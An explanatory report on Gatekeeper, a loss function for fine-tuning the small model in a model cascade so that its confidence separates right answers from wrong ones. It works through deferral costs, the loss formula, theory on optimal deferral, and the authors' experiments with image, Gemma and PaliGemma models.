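# Gatekeeper, a loss function for tuning confidence in model cascades

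## Model cascades and the decision to defer

A model cascade pairs a small machine-learning model with a larger, more accurate one that takes more compute. The small model processes each input first. If its answer looks reliable, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, the cascade defers, which means it passes the input to the large model and returns that model's answer. Gatekeeper is a loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) for the small model. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Gatekeeper* to make the small model's confidence high when it is right and low when it is wrong, so that the cascade defers the inputs the small model is likely to get wrong.

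*Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) explains that large language models can be slow and expensive to run, and that the problem grows as more people use them. A cascade reduces wasted computation by using a much smaller model for the many inputs that are easy enough for it. The idea is older than language models. Rabanser and colleagues trace it to work from 2001 that used cascades to speed up object detection in images.

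Developers can also reduce the cost of running a large model by compressing it, for instance by pruning some of its parameters. Another option is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large model checks it. This still runs the large model on every request, whereas a cascade runs it only on the inputs that the small model defers. Cascades also differ from routers. *Improving cascade routing for structured attribute generation with heterogeneous confidence* distinguishes them by timing, since a router picks a model before any model has produced an answer, while a cascade decides after seeing the first model's output. The cascade therefore has more information, but it has already run the small model by the time it decides.

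The savings depend heavily on the setting. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole et al., 2025) reports communication costs up to 14 times lower when a local device handles some inputs and a cloud server the rest, and rental costs 3 times lower when both models run in the cloud. For models that customers pay for by use, the average price was 2 to 25 times lower than with the best earlier language-model cascades. In *Translate Smart, not Hard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro et al., 2025), a machine translation cascade matched the quality of a larger model while calling it for only 30 to 50% of the inputs. That cascade used a separate tool that estimates translation quality to decide what to defer. Gatekeeper belongs to a simpler family of methods, which base this decision on the small model's own output probabilities.

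### Confidence and the threshold

A classifier, such as a model that names the object in a photograph, produces a probability for each class. The usual confidence score is the highest of these. If a model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, its confidence is 0.90.

Language models need a different score, because they produce a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have a separate set of probabilities at each position. For these, Rabanser and colleagues use negative predictive entropy, averaged over the sequence:

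g(x) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_c p(yₜ = c | x) log p(yₜ = c | x)

Here x is the input, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the inner sum runs over every token c the model could have produced at position t. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. The score is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and it becomes more negative as the spread grows. With three options and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give about −0.39, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give about −1.09, almost the lowest value possible. The two scores can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set has higher entropy and so counts as less confident. Because the entropy score is an average over tokens, one very uncertain token in a long answer barely changes it, even if that token is the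 one that matters.

Whichever confidence score the cascade uses, the operator sets a threshold, τ. If the small model's confidence is at least τ, the cascade keeps its answer. Otherwise, the input goes to the large model. The share of inputs that go to the large model is the deferral ratio, r, and raising τ raises r. An operator who has the capacity to defer 30% of inputs can collect confidence scores on a sample of typical inputs and set τ so that 30% of the scores fall below it.

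This rule does not use the large model. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately, because running the large model to decide whether to defer to it would use up the computation that the cascade is supposed to save. The drawback is that a low score indicates only that the small model may be wrong, not whether the large model would do any better.

The rule comes from selective prediction, an area of research on models that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. Rabanser (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that is unsure whether a tumour is benign and flags the case for a radiologist. A cascade puts a larger model in the radiologist's place. This changes how one should judge the result. Researchers in selective prediction usually ask how accurate a model is on the inputs it chose to answer, but a cascade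 answers everything. The relevant figure is cascade accuracy, which *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) defines as the share of final answers that are correct, whichever model gave them:

cascade accuracy = (1 − r) × (small model's accuracy on the inputs it keeps) + r × (large model's accuracy on the inputs it receives)

### Calibration and separation

Calibration and separation are two properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Separation is how far apart the scores of right and wrong answers are, whatever their absolute values.

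A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a small model answers ten questions and gets seven right, with a confidence of 0.62 on each right answer and 0.58 on each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because all of its answers at 0.62 are right and all of those at 0.58 are wrong. But a threshold of 0.60 separates the two groups, so a cascade would defer exactly the three mistakes. Now suppose a second model also gets seven out of ten right, with a confidence of 0.70 on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deferral because any threshold either keeps all ten answers or defers all ten.

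Engineers often repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores. In the first model, they could map 0.62 to 0.99 and 0.58 to 0.01. The scores would be much closer to the truth, but once the threshold moved to match, the cascade would defer the same three questions as before. More generally, Rabanser notes in the thesis that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct a ranking that puts some wrong answers above some right ones. Correcting the ranking takes a method that can change the order, and one candidate is fine-tuning the small model, as Gatekeeper does.

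Papers in this area use terms loosely. Rabanser and colleagues describe Gatekeeper as a loss for "calibrating" small models, but their goal is high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, which this report calls separation.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose, for the sake of example, that the small model costs 0.2 times as much to run as the large one. Every input goes through the small model, so an input that stays there costs 0.2. An input that the cascade defers costs 0.2 for the first attempt plus 1 for the second, or 1.2 in total. The average cost per input is therefore

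(1 − r) × 0.2 + r × 1.2 = 0.2 + r

in units of one run of the large model. If the cascade defers nothing, the cost is 0.2. If it defers everything, the cost is 1.2, which is 20% more than using the large model alone and skipping the cascade. The two options cost the same at r = 0.8, and above that point the cascade loses money.

If the small model costs c relative to the large one, the cascade saves 1 − c − r per input and breaks even at r = 1 − c. When the small model costs half as much as the large one, for example, the cascade saves something only if it defers fewer than half its inputs. Farinhas and colleagues needed deferral ratios of 30 to 50% in translation, which would give an average cost of 0.5 to 0.7 with a small model that costs 0.2.

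These are averages, and waiting times vary by question. When the small model defers a question to the large model, the user waits for both in turn, which takes longer than asking the large model directly.

### Good and bad deferral

The compute a cascade uses depends only on how many inputs it defers, while its accuracy depends on which ones. Rabanser and colleagues show this with four cascades: one that defers everything, one that defers nothing, one that defers inputs the small model got right, and one that defers only inputs it got wrong.

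Suppose the small model gets 70 of 100 inputs right, and the large model gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. Deferral can then correct the small model's errors on those 20 inputs, but both models get the remaining 10 wrong. The table also includes random deferral for comparison.

| What the cascade defers | Deferral ratio | Cost per input | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 | 1.2 | 90% |
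| Nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 30 inputs the small model had right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 30 inputs at random | 0.3 | 0.5 | 76% (on average) |
| The 30 inputs the small model had wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90% |

Deferring everything is wasteful, because the large model alone would reach the same 90% accuracy at a cost of 1. Deferring nothing has the lowest cost but gets 20 fewer answers right. The last three rows all have half the large model's cost, but their accuracy ranges from no improvement to the large model's full accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use the term deferral performance for how close a cascade comes to the ideal in the last row, and they designed Gatekeeper to improve it.

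Even the ideal cascade in this example defers some inputs without improving accuracy. The large model gets only 20 of the 30 deferred inputs right, so its accuracy on them is 67%, compared with 90% overall. A cascade that could recognise and keep the 10 inputs both models get wrong would reach the same accuracy at a cost of 0.4, but the small model's confidence doesn't distinguish them from the other 20.

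The example also assumes, as Rabanser and colleagues do for their own cascades, that the small model is strictly less capable, so it is likely to make any mistake the large one makes. If the small model is sometimes right when the large one is wrong, deferring can replace a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the third row could then fall below 70%.

A cascade's performance depends on the small model's accuracy as well as on deferral. Suppose a new training method produced perfect deferral but left the small model with 60 right answers instead of 70. The cascade would have to defer 40 inputs to reach 90% accuracy, at a cost of 0.6. That is still much better than random deferral, but worse than perfect deferral with the original model, and possibly worse than fairly good deferral with it. This matters for Gatekeeper because its fine-tuning can lower the small model's accuracy.

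### Where Gatekeeper comes from

Stephan Rabanser developed Gatekeeper as a student researcher at Google while working on a doctorate at the University of Toronto. The paper's other seven authors are from Google. In the thesis acknowledgements, Rabanser thanks the Google Research team in Zurich for supporting the work on cascades, particularly two managers there, Nathalie Rauschmayr and Achin Kulshrestha, who are also co-authors of the paper.

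The 2025 thesis is about selective prediction. It proposes a way to detect unreliable predictions from a model's training checkpoints, studies how privacy protections affect such methods, and analyses what keeps a selective model from performing ideally. It also shows how a dishonest operator could fake uncertainty to deny service to particular people. Rabanser lists Gatekeeper among the research left out of the thesis. The two are still closely connected, because the thesis names "a more powerful model" as one of the places to which an abstaining model can send a case.

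The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025 under the title *I know what I don't know*, which Google's research site still uses. It had been renamed *Gatekeeper* by 18 July 2025, when Rabanser and colleagues presented it at a workshop on small, on-device models at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. They posted a revised preprint in October 2025, after Rabanser had moved to Princeton. The research index ML Anthology lists the paper under NeurIPS 2025, another major machine-learning conference.

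## How the Gatekeeper loss works and what theory says of it

Gatekeeper changes how developers train the small model and leaves the rest of the cascade alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe three stages:

1. **Ordinary training.** Developers start with a small model that has already learned its task. It may have learned from labelled examples alone or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.
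2. **Fine-tuning.** They train the small model further with the Gatekeeper loss.
3. **Thresholding.** They apply the usual threshold, τ, to the highest class probability for classifiers or to the negative predictive entropy for language models.

### The loss, with a worked example

During fine-tuning, the small model processes training examples in batches. The loss handles each example differently depending on whether the model's current prediction is right:

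L = α · L_corr + (1 − α) · L_incorr

L_corr = (1/N) Σ CE(p, y), summed over the examples the model gets right

L_incorr = (1/N) Σ KL(p ‖ U), summed over the examples the model gets wrong

Here N is the number of examples in the batch, p is the model's set of class probabilities, y is the correct label, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.

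CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It equals −log of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so it falls to 0 as that probability approaches 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals Σ p_c log(p_c · C), where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c and C is the number of classes. It is 0 when all classes have equal probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when one class has probability 1.

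Suppose a model with three classes outputs the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so it predicts the first class. If the first class is correct, the example's loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, and training reduces it by pushing 0.6 towards 1. If the first class is wrong, the loss is

0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = 0.201

and training reduces it by pushing all three probabilities towards one third. For a batch with one example of each kind and α = 0.3, the loss is (0.3 × 0.511 + 0.7 × 0.201) / 2, or about 0.147.

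A low α puts more weight on reducing confidence in mistakes, and a high α puts more on raising confidence in correct answers. The balance also depends on how often the model is right, because both sums are divided by the whole batch size. If the model gets 90% of its training examples right, there are nine correct answers for every mistake, so even with equal weights (α = 0.5), cross-entropy applies to most of the examples. This could matter when a model is tuned on data it has already trained on, since it tends to make fewer mistakes there. Rabanser and colleagues used the same training data for both stages with their language models.

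For models that produce text, the loss compares the model's predicted token with the reference token at each position. It applies cross-entropy where the tokens match and KL where they differ. A token can therefore count as a mistake even when the whole answer is fine, for example because the model chose a synonym.

For a single token, KL(p ‖ U) equals the negative entropy, which these models use as the confidence score for deferral, plus log C. In the example above, that is −0.898 + 1.099 = 0.201. Reducing the KL term on a wrong token therefore reduces the confidence score by the same amount at that position.

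### Lowering confidence without correcting the answer

The KL term doesn't use the correct label. In the example, the loss for a wrong prediction is 0.201 whether the correct class is the second or the third. Ordinary cross-entropy would be 1.204 for the second and 2.303 for the third, and training on it would raise the probability of the correct class. Gatekeeper lowers the model's confidence in its mistakes but doesn't train it to correct them.

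This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that the small model becomes less accurate at low α. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so an update that flattens its output on one mistake can also turn a barely right answer to a similar input into a wrong one. The loss then applies the KL term to that input and no longer trains the model towards the correct label. Learning from similar examples can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, but a low α gives that learning less weight.

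A model can bring this loss close to zero either by being right and confident on every example or by being wrong on every example with nearly uniform probabilities. Minimizing the loss does not favor the first outcome, so fine-tuning has to start from a model that already performs well, and α has to be high enough to preserve that performance.

### Why this is separation rather than calibration

A model that minimises the Gatekeeper loss will generally not be calibrated. Suppose a two-class model cannot distinguish between the inputs in some group, and its prediction is right for 70% of them. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model's confidence on the group is 0.70, the calibrated value. The confidence that minimises the Gatekeeper loss depends on the developer's choice of α, even though the model's accuracy is still 70%. It is about 0.61 if α is 0.1, 0.78 if α is 0.3, and 0.93 if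 α is 0.5.

The order of the scores is still sensible, and a threshold needs only this order. With α = 0.3, a group on which the model is right 90% of the time would get a confidence of about 0.98, well above the 0.78 for the group at 70%. *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) makes the related point that there is no proof that reducing calibration error makes a model's uncertainty match its errors more closely.

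### Where the idea comes from

Rabanser and colleagues say that Outlier Exposure, a method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, uses a similar loss. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned trained classifiers with cross-entropy on ordinary examples while pushing the output towards a uniform distribution on a separate set of outliers. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, with the detector set to catch 95% of the outliers.

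Gatekeeper replaces the outliers with examples the model itself gets wrong. A uniform output is reasonable for an outlier, which belongs to none of the classes, but a misclassified example has a correct class that the model might have learned. Hendrycks and colleagues could choose a weight for the outlier term that had a negligible effect on accuracy, whereas Gatekeeper's equivalent term trades off more directly against accuracy.

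The two methods also measure distance from the uniform distribution in opposite directions, which matters most for confident mistakes. For an output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the downward push on the raw score behind the leading class's probability is 0.23 with Gatekeeper's KL term and 0.27 with Outlier Exposure's, before weighting. For an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the push falls to 0.09 with Gatekeeper but rises to 0.65 with Outlier Exposure. Gatekeeper therefore pushes weakly on the most confident mistakes, which a threshold is also least likely to catch.

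Another related method is a confidence penalty from 2017, whose formula appears in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023). The penalty adds the negative entropy of the output to the loss for every example, right or wrong. Gatekeeper's KL term is the same quantity plus a constant, but it applies only to mistakes, which trains the model to treat right and wrong answers differently.

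Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues had already trained small models for cascades in *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021). They divided the training examples into easy and hard ones in advance. In one version, the easy examples came from a chosen set of classes. In another, an example was easy if the large model's top probability was well above its second-highest. The small model learned to imitate the large one on easy examples and to be less confident on hard ones.

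Gatekeeper divides the examples during training, according to whether the small model currently gets each one right, rather than fixing the division in advance. An example can therefore move from one group to the other as the model changes. But with the earlier method, the model still learns something about the correct answer to a hard example, because the target gives the correct class more weight. With three classes and a smoothing weight of 0.6, the target is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.2 for each of the others.

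On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the specially trained cascade of Rawat and colleagues came close to the large model's accuracy by deferring about 40% of inputs. A cascade whose small model had gone through ordinary distillation did the same, so the special training was not the only source of the gains they reported. The special training helped more on the classes they had marked as easy.

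### The optimal deferral rule

Gatekeeper is meant to make the small model's confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) asked whether this is the right basis for deciding when to defer to a larger model. The lead author, Wittawat Jitkrittum, later co-wrote the Gatekeeper paper.

They looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors while deferring no more than a given share of inputs. This limit is equivalent to charging a fixed cost, c, for each deferral, which makes it possible to consider each input separately. Keeping an input costs the probability that the small model is wrong. Deferring it costs the probability that the large model is wrong, plus c. The best rule picks the cheaper option, so it defers when

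P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > c

The cost c is in units of accuracy. If c is 0.1, a call to the large model is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of being right on input A and the large model has a 90% chance. On input B, both have a 30% chance. The optimal rule defers A, because the large model is 40 percentage points more likely to be right, and keeps B, because the large model is no more likely to be right. A confidence threshold would defer B first, because the small model is less likely to be right on it.

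Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that deferring based on the small model's confidence alone gives the same trade-off between accuracy and deferral as the optimal rule if ranking inputs by the small model's chance of being right produces the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the large model's. The rankings agree, for example, if the large model is equally likely to be right on every input.

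This isn't guaranteed even if, as Rabanser and colleagues assume, the small model makes every mistake the large model makes, because the cascade can still waste calls to the large model on inputs that both get wrong.

Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) shows that if the small model is perfectly calibrated and the large model's error rate is treated as constant, the best threshold is the large model's accuracy minus the cost of a call. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.8, and an operator could keep it after switching to another calibrated small model. Gatekeeper's scores shift with α, so an operator would need to set τ again after each round of fine-tuning.

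According to *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), at the best threshold, the large model's average advantage on inputs with that confidence score equals the weighted cost of calling it. This condition does not require calibration or a constant error rate. An operator could estimate the advantage by running both models on a sample of inputs. This would improve the choice of threshold, but it could not distinguish between two inputs with the same score.

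### When the small model's confidence is not enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues compared confidence-based deferral with learned deferral rules in three settings where the two rankings differ. Each learned rule was a very small neural network that used the small model's class probabilities to estimate, for instance, whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. They trained it on both models' answers, but at run time it made its estimate without the large model.

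In the first setting, the large model was a dog specialist. The small model had trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the large one had trained on the 119 dog classes and only a small share of the other images. When the small model had low confidence on an image that wasn't of a dog, a confidence threshold sent it to the specialist, which was even less likely to classify it correctly. The learned rules could pick out the dogs, and they were more accurate than the threshold, especially when the cascade deferred few inputs. When the large model had trained on all the images, confidence did about as well as the learned rules.

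To test noisy labels, the researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Both models were then bad at those classes, so calling the large one wasted compute. Confidence-based deferral still sent these images to the large model, while the learned rules could leave them with the small model.

In the last setting, the class balance shifted between training and test data. Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the best learned rule deferred images from those classes more often. The rule's advantage over deferral based on confidence grew as more classes became rare.

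Gatekeeper would not solve these problems, because its loss does not measure where the large model does better, and it could make some of them worse. A training example with a random label will usually count as a mistake, so fine-tuning would lower the small model's confidence on similar inputs and the cascade would defer more of them. If the large model is a specialist, better separation would send more of the small model's mistakes to a model that cannot correct them.

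Learned rules have their own weaknesses. In one version of the dog experiment, a learned rule fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images, even though its network was tiny. Combining such a rule with Gatekeeper may also be difficult, because the rule relies on patterns in the small model's probabilities, and Gatekeeper flattens those probabilities on the very inputs where the rule relies on them most.

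Another approach is to train the models and the deferral rule together. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) weights the loss at each model by the probability that the cascade stops there. Each decision to defer then depends on the errors expected from later models. This requires training the whole cascade, whereas Gatekeeper works even when the developer cannot change the large model.

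### Why rescaling cannot fix a bad ranking

Even when only the small model's chance of being right matters, its confidence may rank inputs badly. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied how far real models fall short of a perfect ranking by comparing accuracy at each level of coverage, the share of inputs the model answers itself (1 − r in a cascade).

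For a model that is right 70% of the time, a perfect ranking would put all the right answers first. The model could then answer 70% of inputs with 100% accuracy. At higher coverage it would have to include mistakes, so its accuracy at a coverage of 87.5% would be 0.7 / 0.875, or 80%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot showed that five sources of error together set an upper limit on the gap:

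| Source | What it means | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some inputs are ambiguous or have unreliable labels | Repeated labelling, training that tolerates noise |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to learn the task fully | A larger model, distillation |
| Ranking error | Some likely mistakes score above likely right answers | Scores that use more information about each input |
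| Statistical noise | The sample used for measurement is finite | More validation data |
| Optimisation error and data shift | Training is imperfect, or new inputs differ from the training data | Methods that adapt to the new data |

The five do not add up exactly to the gap, and they can interact. For instance, a larger model often has less approximation error and ranks its answers better. Gatekeeper is meant to reduce ranking error, but it can increase approximation error if the small model loses accuracy. Data shift is a separate problem, and *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* tests whether Gatekeeper still helps when the data shifts.

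Many recalibration methods do not change ranking error because they preserve the order of the scores, so the cascade defers the same inputs as before. Some methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives the same score to every input whose original score falls within a given range, which removes useful differences between them.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. With three or more classes, this can change how inputs rank by confidence, but only for unusual combinations of scores. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration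 but left the gap largely unchanged.

Retraining can do more because it changes how the model processes each input. Two inputs that had the same confidence before can end up with very different confidence, if the model can learn a feature that distinguishes its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot found a slight improvement from self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the model learns. They found the largest improvement from averaging five separately trained networks, though running five small models would use up much of the computation a cascade saves.

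A smaller gap does not always mean better answers, because the ideal accuracy depends on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the 70% model is 88% accurate at 70% coverage, a gap of 12 points. If retraining lowers its overall accuracy to 60%, the ideal at that coverage falls from 100% to about 86%. If the retrained model is 84% accurate on the inputs it keeps, its gap is only about 2 points, but it gives more wrong answers than before.

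## The authors' experiments on images, language and vision-language tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested Gatekeeper on twelve datasets. In each test, they fine-tuned the small model at several values of α and compared the results with a baseline, the same model without Gatekeeper.

| Task | Datasets | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Small custom network | ResNet-18 |
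| Image classification | Food-101, TinyImageNet | MobileNet V3 Small | ResNet-50 |
| Text questions | ARC-easy, ARC-challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
| Questions about images | VQAv2, AI2D | PaliGemma 1B | PaliGemma 7B |
| Image captions | COCO captions, Screen2Words | PaliGemma 1B | PaliGemma 7B |

### How they measured success

The overlap of confidence scores, s_o, measures separation. The researchers drew one smooth density curve for the small model's scores on its right answers and another for its scores on wrong ones, then found the area that lies under both:

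s_o = ∫ min(p_corr(c), p_incorr(c)) dc

Each curve has an area of 1, so s_o is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. As a rough example, suppose 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have a confidence above 0.8. With two bands, above and below 0.8, the overlap is min(0.8, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.5.

Overlap is the same whether a model is more confident in its right answers or its wrong ones, so a model that was always more confident in its mistakes would also get a perfect 0. For the image tests, the researchers therefore also plotted ROC curves. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is random and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

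Deferral performance, s_d, describes the cascade. As the deferral ratio r rises from 0 to 1, cascade accuracy goes from the small model's accuracy, p_s, to the large model's, p_l. Random deferral gives a straight line between these two points. The ideal curve, which defers the small model's mistakes first, rises faster and then stays flat:

acc_ideal(r) = p_s + r · (p_l − p_s) / (1 − p_s) when r ≤ 1 − p_s, and p_l after that

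s_d = (area between the actual curve and the random line) / (area between the ideal curve and the random line)

In the earlier example, the small model has 70% accuracy and the large one has 90%. The ideal curve reaches 90% at r = 0.3, while the random line reaches it only at r = 1. The area between them is p_s(p_l − p_s)/2, or 0.07, so ideal deferral beats random deferral by an average of 7 percentage points across all deferral ratios. A cascade with an s_d of 0.5 beats random deferral by half as much, an average of 3.5 points.

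The ideal curve assumes that the small model gets wrong every input that the large model gets wrong, so in the example the large model corrects only 20 of the small model's 30 mistakes. If the two models' errors were independent, the large model would correct 27 of the 30, and a cascade that deferred exactly those 30 inputs would be 97% accurate, compared with 90% on the ideal curve. Even when the assumption holds, a cascade could beat the curve. If it deferred only the 20 correctable mistakes, it would reach 90% at r = 0.2, where the ideal curve is at 83%.

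The measure also gives every deferral ratio equal weight, including ratios so high that the cascade costs more than the large model alone.

Finally, the researchers measured the small model's accuracy on all inputs. They reported it separately because s_d measures a cascade's progress from the small model's accuracy towards the large model's, so a cascade can score well even if its small model has become less accurate.

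### Image classification

For the two CIFAR datasets, the small model had two convolutional layers and, in its ten-class version, about 137,000 parameters. For Food-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of dish) and TinyImageNet (200 classes of objects), it was MobileNet V3 Small, a network designed for phones. MobileNet first learned from ResNet-50 by distillation. This probably makes the two models' mistakes more alike, which fits the assumption behind the ideal curve.

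Lower values of α reduced the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers and improved deferral performance, but made the small model less accurate. At high values of α, its accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, but deferral performance improved less. Across all the models, those with better deferral performance tended to be less accurate, and the baseline was often the most accurate.

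Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as the small model "unlearning" the harder inputs and concentrating on the easier ones. They compare the trade-off to those in fairness and privacy research, where a model also gives up some accuracy to gain another property. They do not recommend a single value of α, because the right balance depends on how much accuracy a developer is willing to lose.

They also plotted cascade accuracy at several fixed deferral ratios, which tests more directly whether the whole system improves. But their discussion of this plot covers only the small model's accuracy, which generally falls as α approaches 0.

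These tests used standard image datasets without added noise or blur. According to *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, most earlier research on cascades also used clean data similar to the training data.

### Language models

Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B are open language models from Google with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. ARC-easy and ARC-challenge contain school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

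The researchers started with versions of both models that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned both in the ordinary way on each dataset's training questions, to teach them the task and the expected answer format. They then fine-tuned only the small model with Gatekeeper, on the same questions, and tested the cascade on separate ones. They acknowledge that in some applications a developer could adjust the large model for deferral too. One way would presumably be to train it to do better on the inputs it is likely to receive.

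The pattern was similar to that for images. Low α improved deferral more but reduced accuracy, while high α kept accuracy close to the baseline without improving separation much. The high-α models also had extra training, with most of the loss's weight on tokens they already got right, so their results help rule out extra training alone as the cause of better deferral. The improvement seems to come mainly from the penalty on confident mistakes.

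The two Gemma models are much closer in size than the CIFAR models, which makes it harder to save computation. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, Gemma 2B needs about 29% as much as Gemma 7B, so the cascade saves computation only if it defers fewer than 71% of questions.

The small and large models also come from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues did not extensively test other families in their language and vision-language experiments, and they list this as a limitation. Models from one family are likely to share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes. In a cascade of models from different developers, the large model might correct more of the small one's errors, but it might also get wrong some questions the small one had right.

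### Comparisons with other methods

The researchers also tried to improve the baseline language model with prompts alone. In one version, they told the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain, and in the other, they told it to answer "N" instead. Neither prompt reliably improved separation or deferral. The model often remained overconfident and gave a wrong answer where it should have answered "N".

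These are fairly weak competitors. Both require only prompting the model, while Gatekeeper needs access to its parameters and a set of labelled examples. With the same access, a developer could train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mahaut and colleagues, who found that this kind of method gave the most trustworthy confidence scores. The classifier would also leave the small model's answers unchanged, avoiding the loss of accuracy that comes with a low α.

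A June 2025 revision of the Gatekeeper paper added comparisons with two earlier methods for deciding what to defer. One of them trains a rule to combine several quantiles of the token-level uncertainty, including values for the most uncertain tokens, rather than relying on an average over the whole answer. Its developers chose to learn the combination because they found that no single quantile worked best on every dataset.

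Most of the evidence for Gatekeeper comes from comparisons with one untuned baseline, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. These comparisons show that fine-tuning with this loss improves deferral over leaving the model untuned, but they provide less evidence on whether the loss is the best use of the same training data.

### How large the gains are

In the February 2025 version of the paper, the researchers reported that Gatekeeper improved deferral performance over the baseline by 0.72x on CIFAR-100, 2x on TinyImageNet, 7x on ARC-easy and 10x on ARC-challenge. The 0.72x figure probably means an increase of 72%, since they describe it as an improvement and a ratio of 0.72 would normally mean a decline. If so, "2x" could mean that deferral performance either doubled or tripled.

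The largest factors are not necessarily the largest gains, because the same gain produces a larger factor when the starting value is lower. Suppose deferral performance rises from 0.02 to 0.20 in a cascade whose models have accuracies of 70% and 90%. That is a tenfold improvement, but the cascade's average advantage over random deferral grows only from 0.14 to 1.4 percentage points. If deferral performance instead rises from 0.50 to 0.86, the factor is 1.72, but the advantage grows from 3.5 to 6 points.

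The factors also suggest that the baselines were low. Deferral performance is unlikely to be much above 1, because the small model's confidence does not indicate which of its mistakes the large model can correct. A tenfold improvement therefore suggests a baseline of about 0.1 or below, and a sevenfold improvement suggests about 0.14 or below. Before Gatekeeper, Gemma 2B's entropy was probably little better than chance for choosing which ARC questions to defer. The ARC results suggest that Gatekeeper can help when a model's confidence is almost useless, but the factors alone don't show how close the tuned model came to ideal deferral.

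The paper presents its main results as plots, without a table of exact values. This makes it hard to compare the size of the gain across tasks or to weigh it against the small model's loss of accuracy.

### Vision-language models

PaliGemma models take an image and text as input and produce text. The paper calls the two versions 1B and 7B, although the PaliGemma report it cites describes a model with 3 billion parameters. As with Gemma, the researchers fine-tuned both models on each task, then fine-tuned only the small one with Gatekeeper.

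VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and AI2D contains questions about diagrams. The researchers treated both as classification tasks, with each answer either right or wrong, and again found that lower α gave better deferral. They also tried the two prompts here, but PaliGemma returned no responses to them, perhaps because it was trained to take prompts in a fixed format.

Captions are harder to mark. COCO captions describe everyday photographs and Screen2Words captions summarise the screens of mobile apps, and in both cases many different captions can be correct. The researchers asked Gemini, a larger Google model, whether each generated caption meant the same as a reference caption. They then turned the log-likelihoods of its two possible answers, ℓ_same and ℓ_diff, into a "factuality score":

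score = exp(ℓ_same) / (exp(ℓ_same) + exp(ℓ_diff))

For example, log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −2.5 give a score of 0.88. The score is a number between 0 and 1 and does not sort captions into right and wrong, so the researchers could not calculate the overlap s_o. Instead, they used the correlation between the small model's confidence and the factuality score, and they calculated deferral performance with factuality in place of accuracy.

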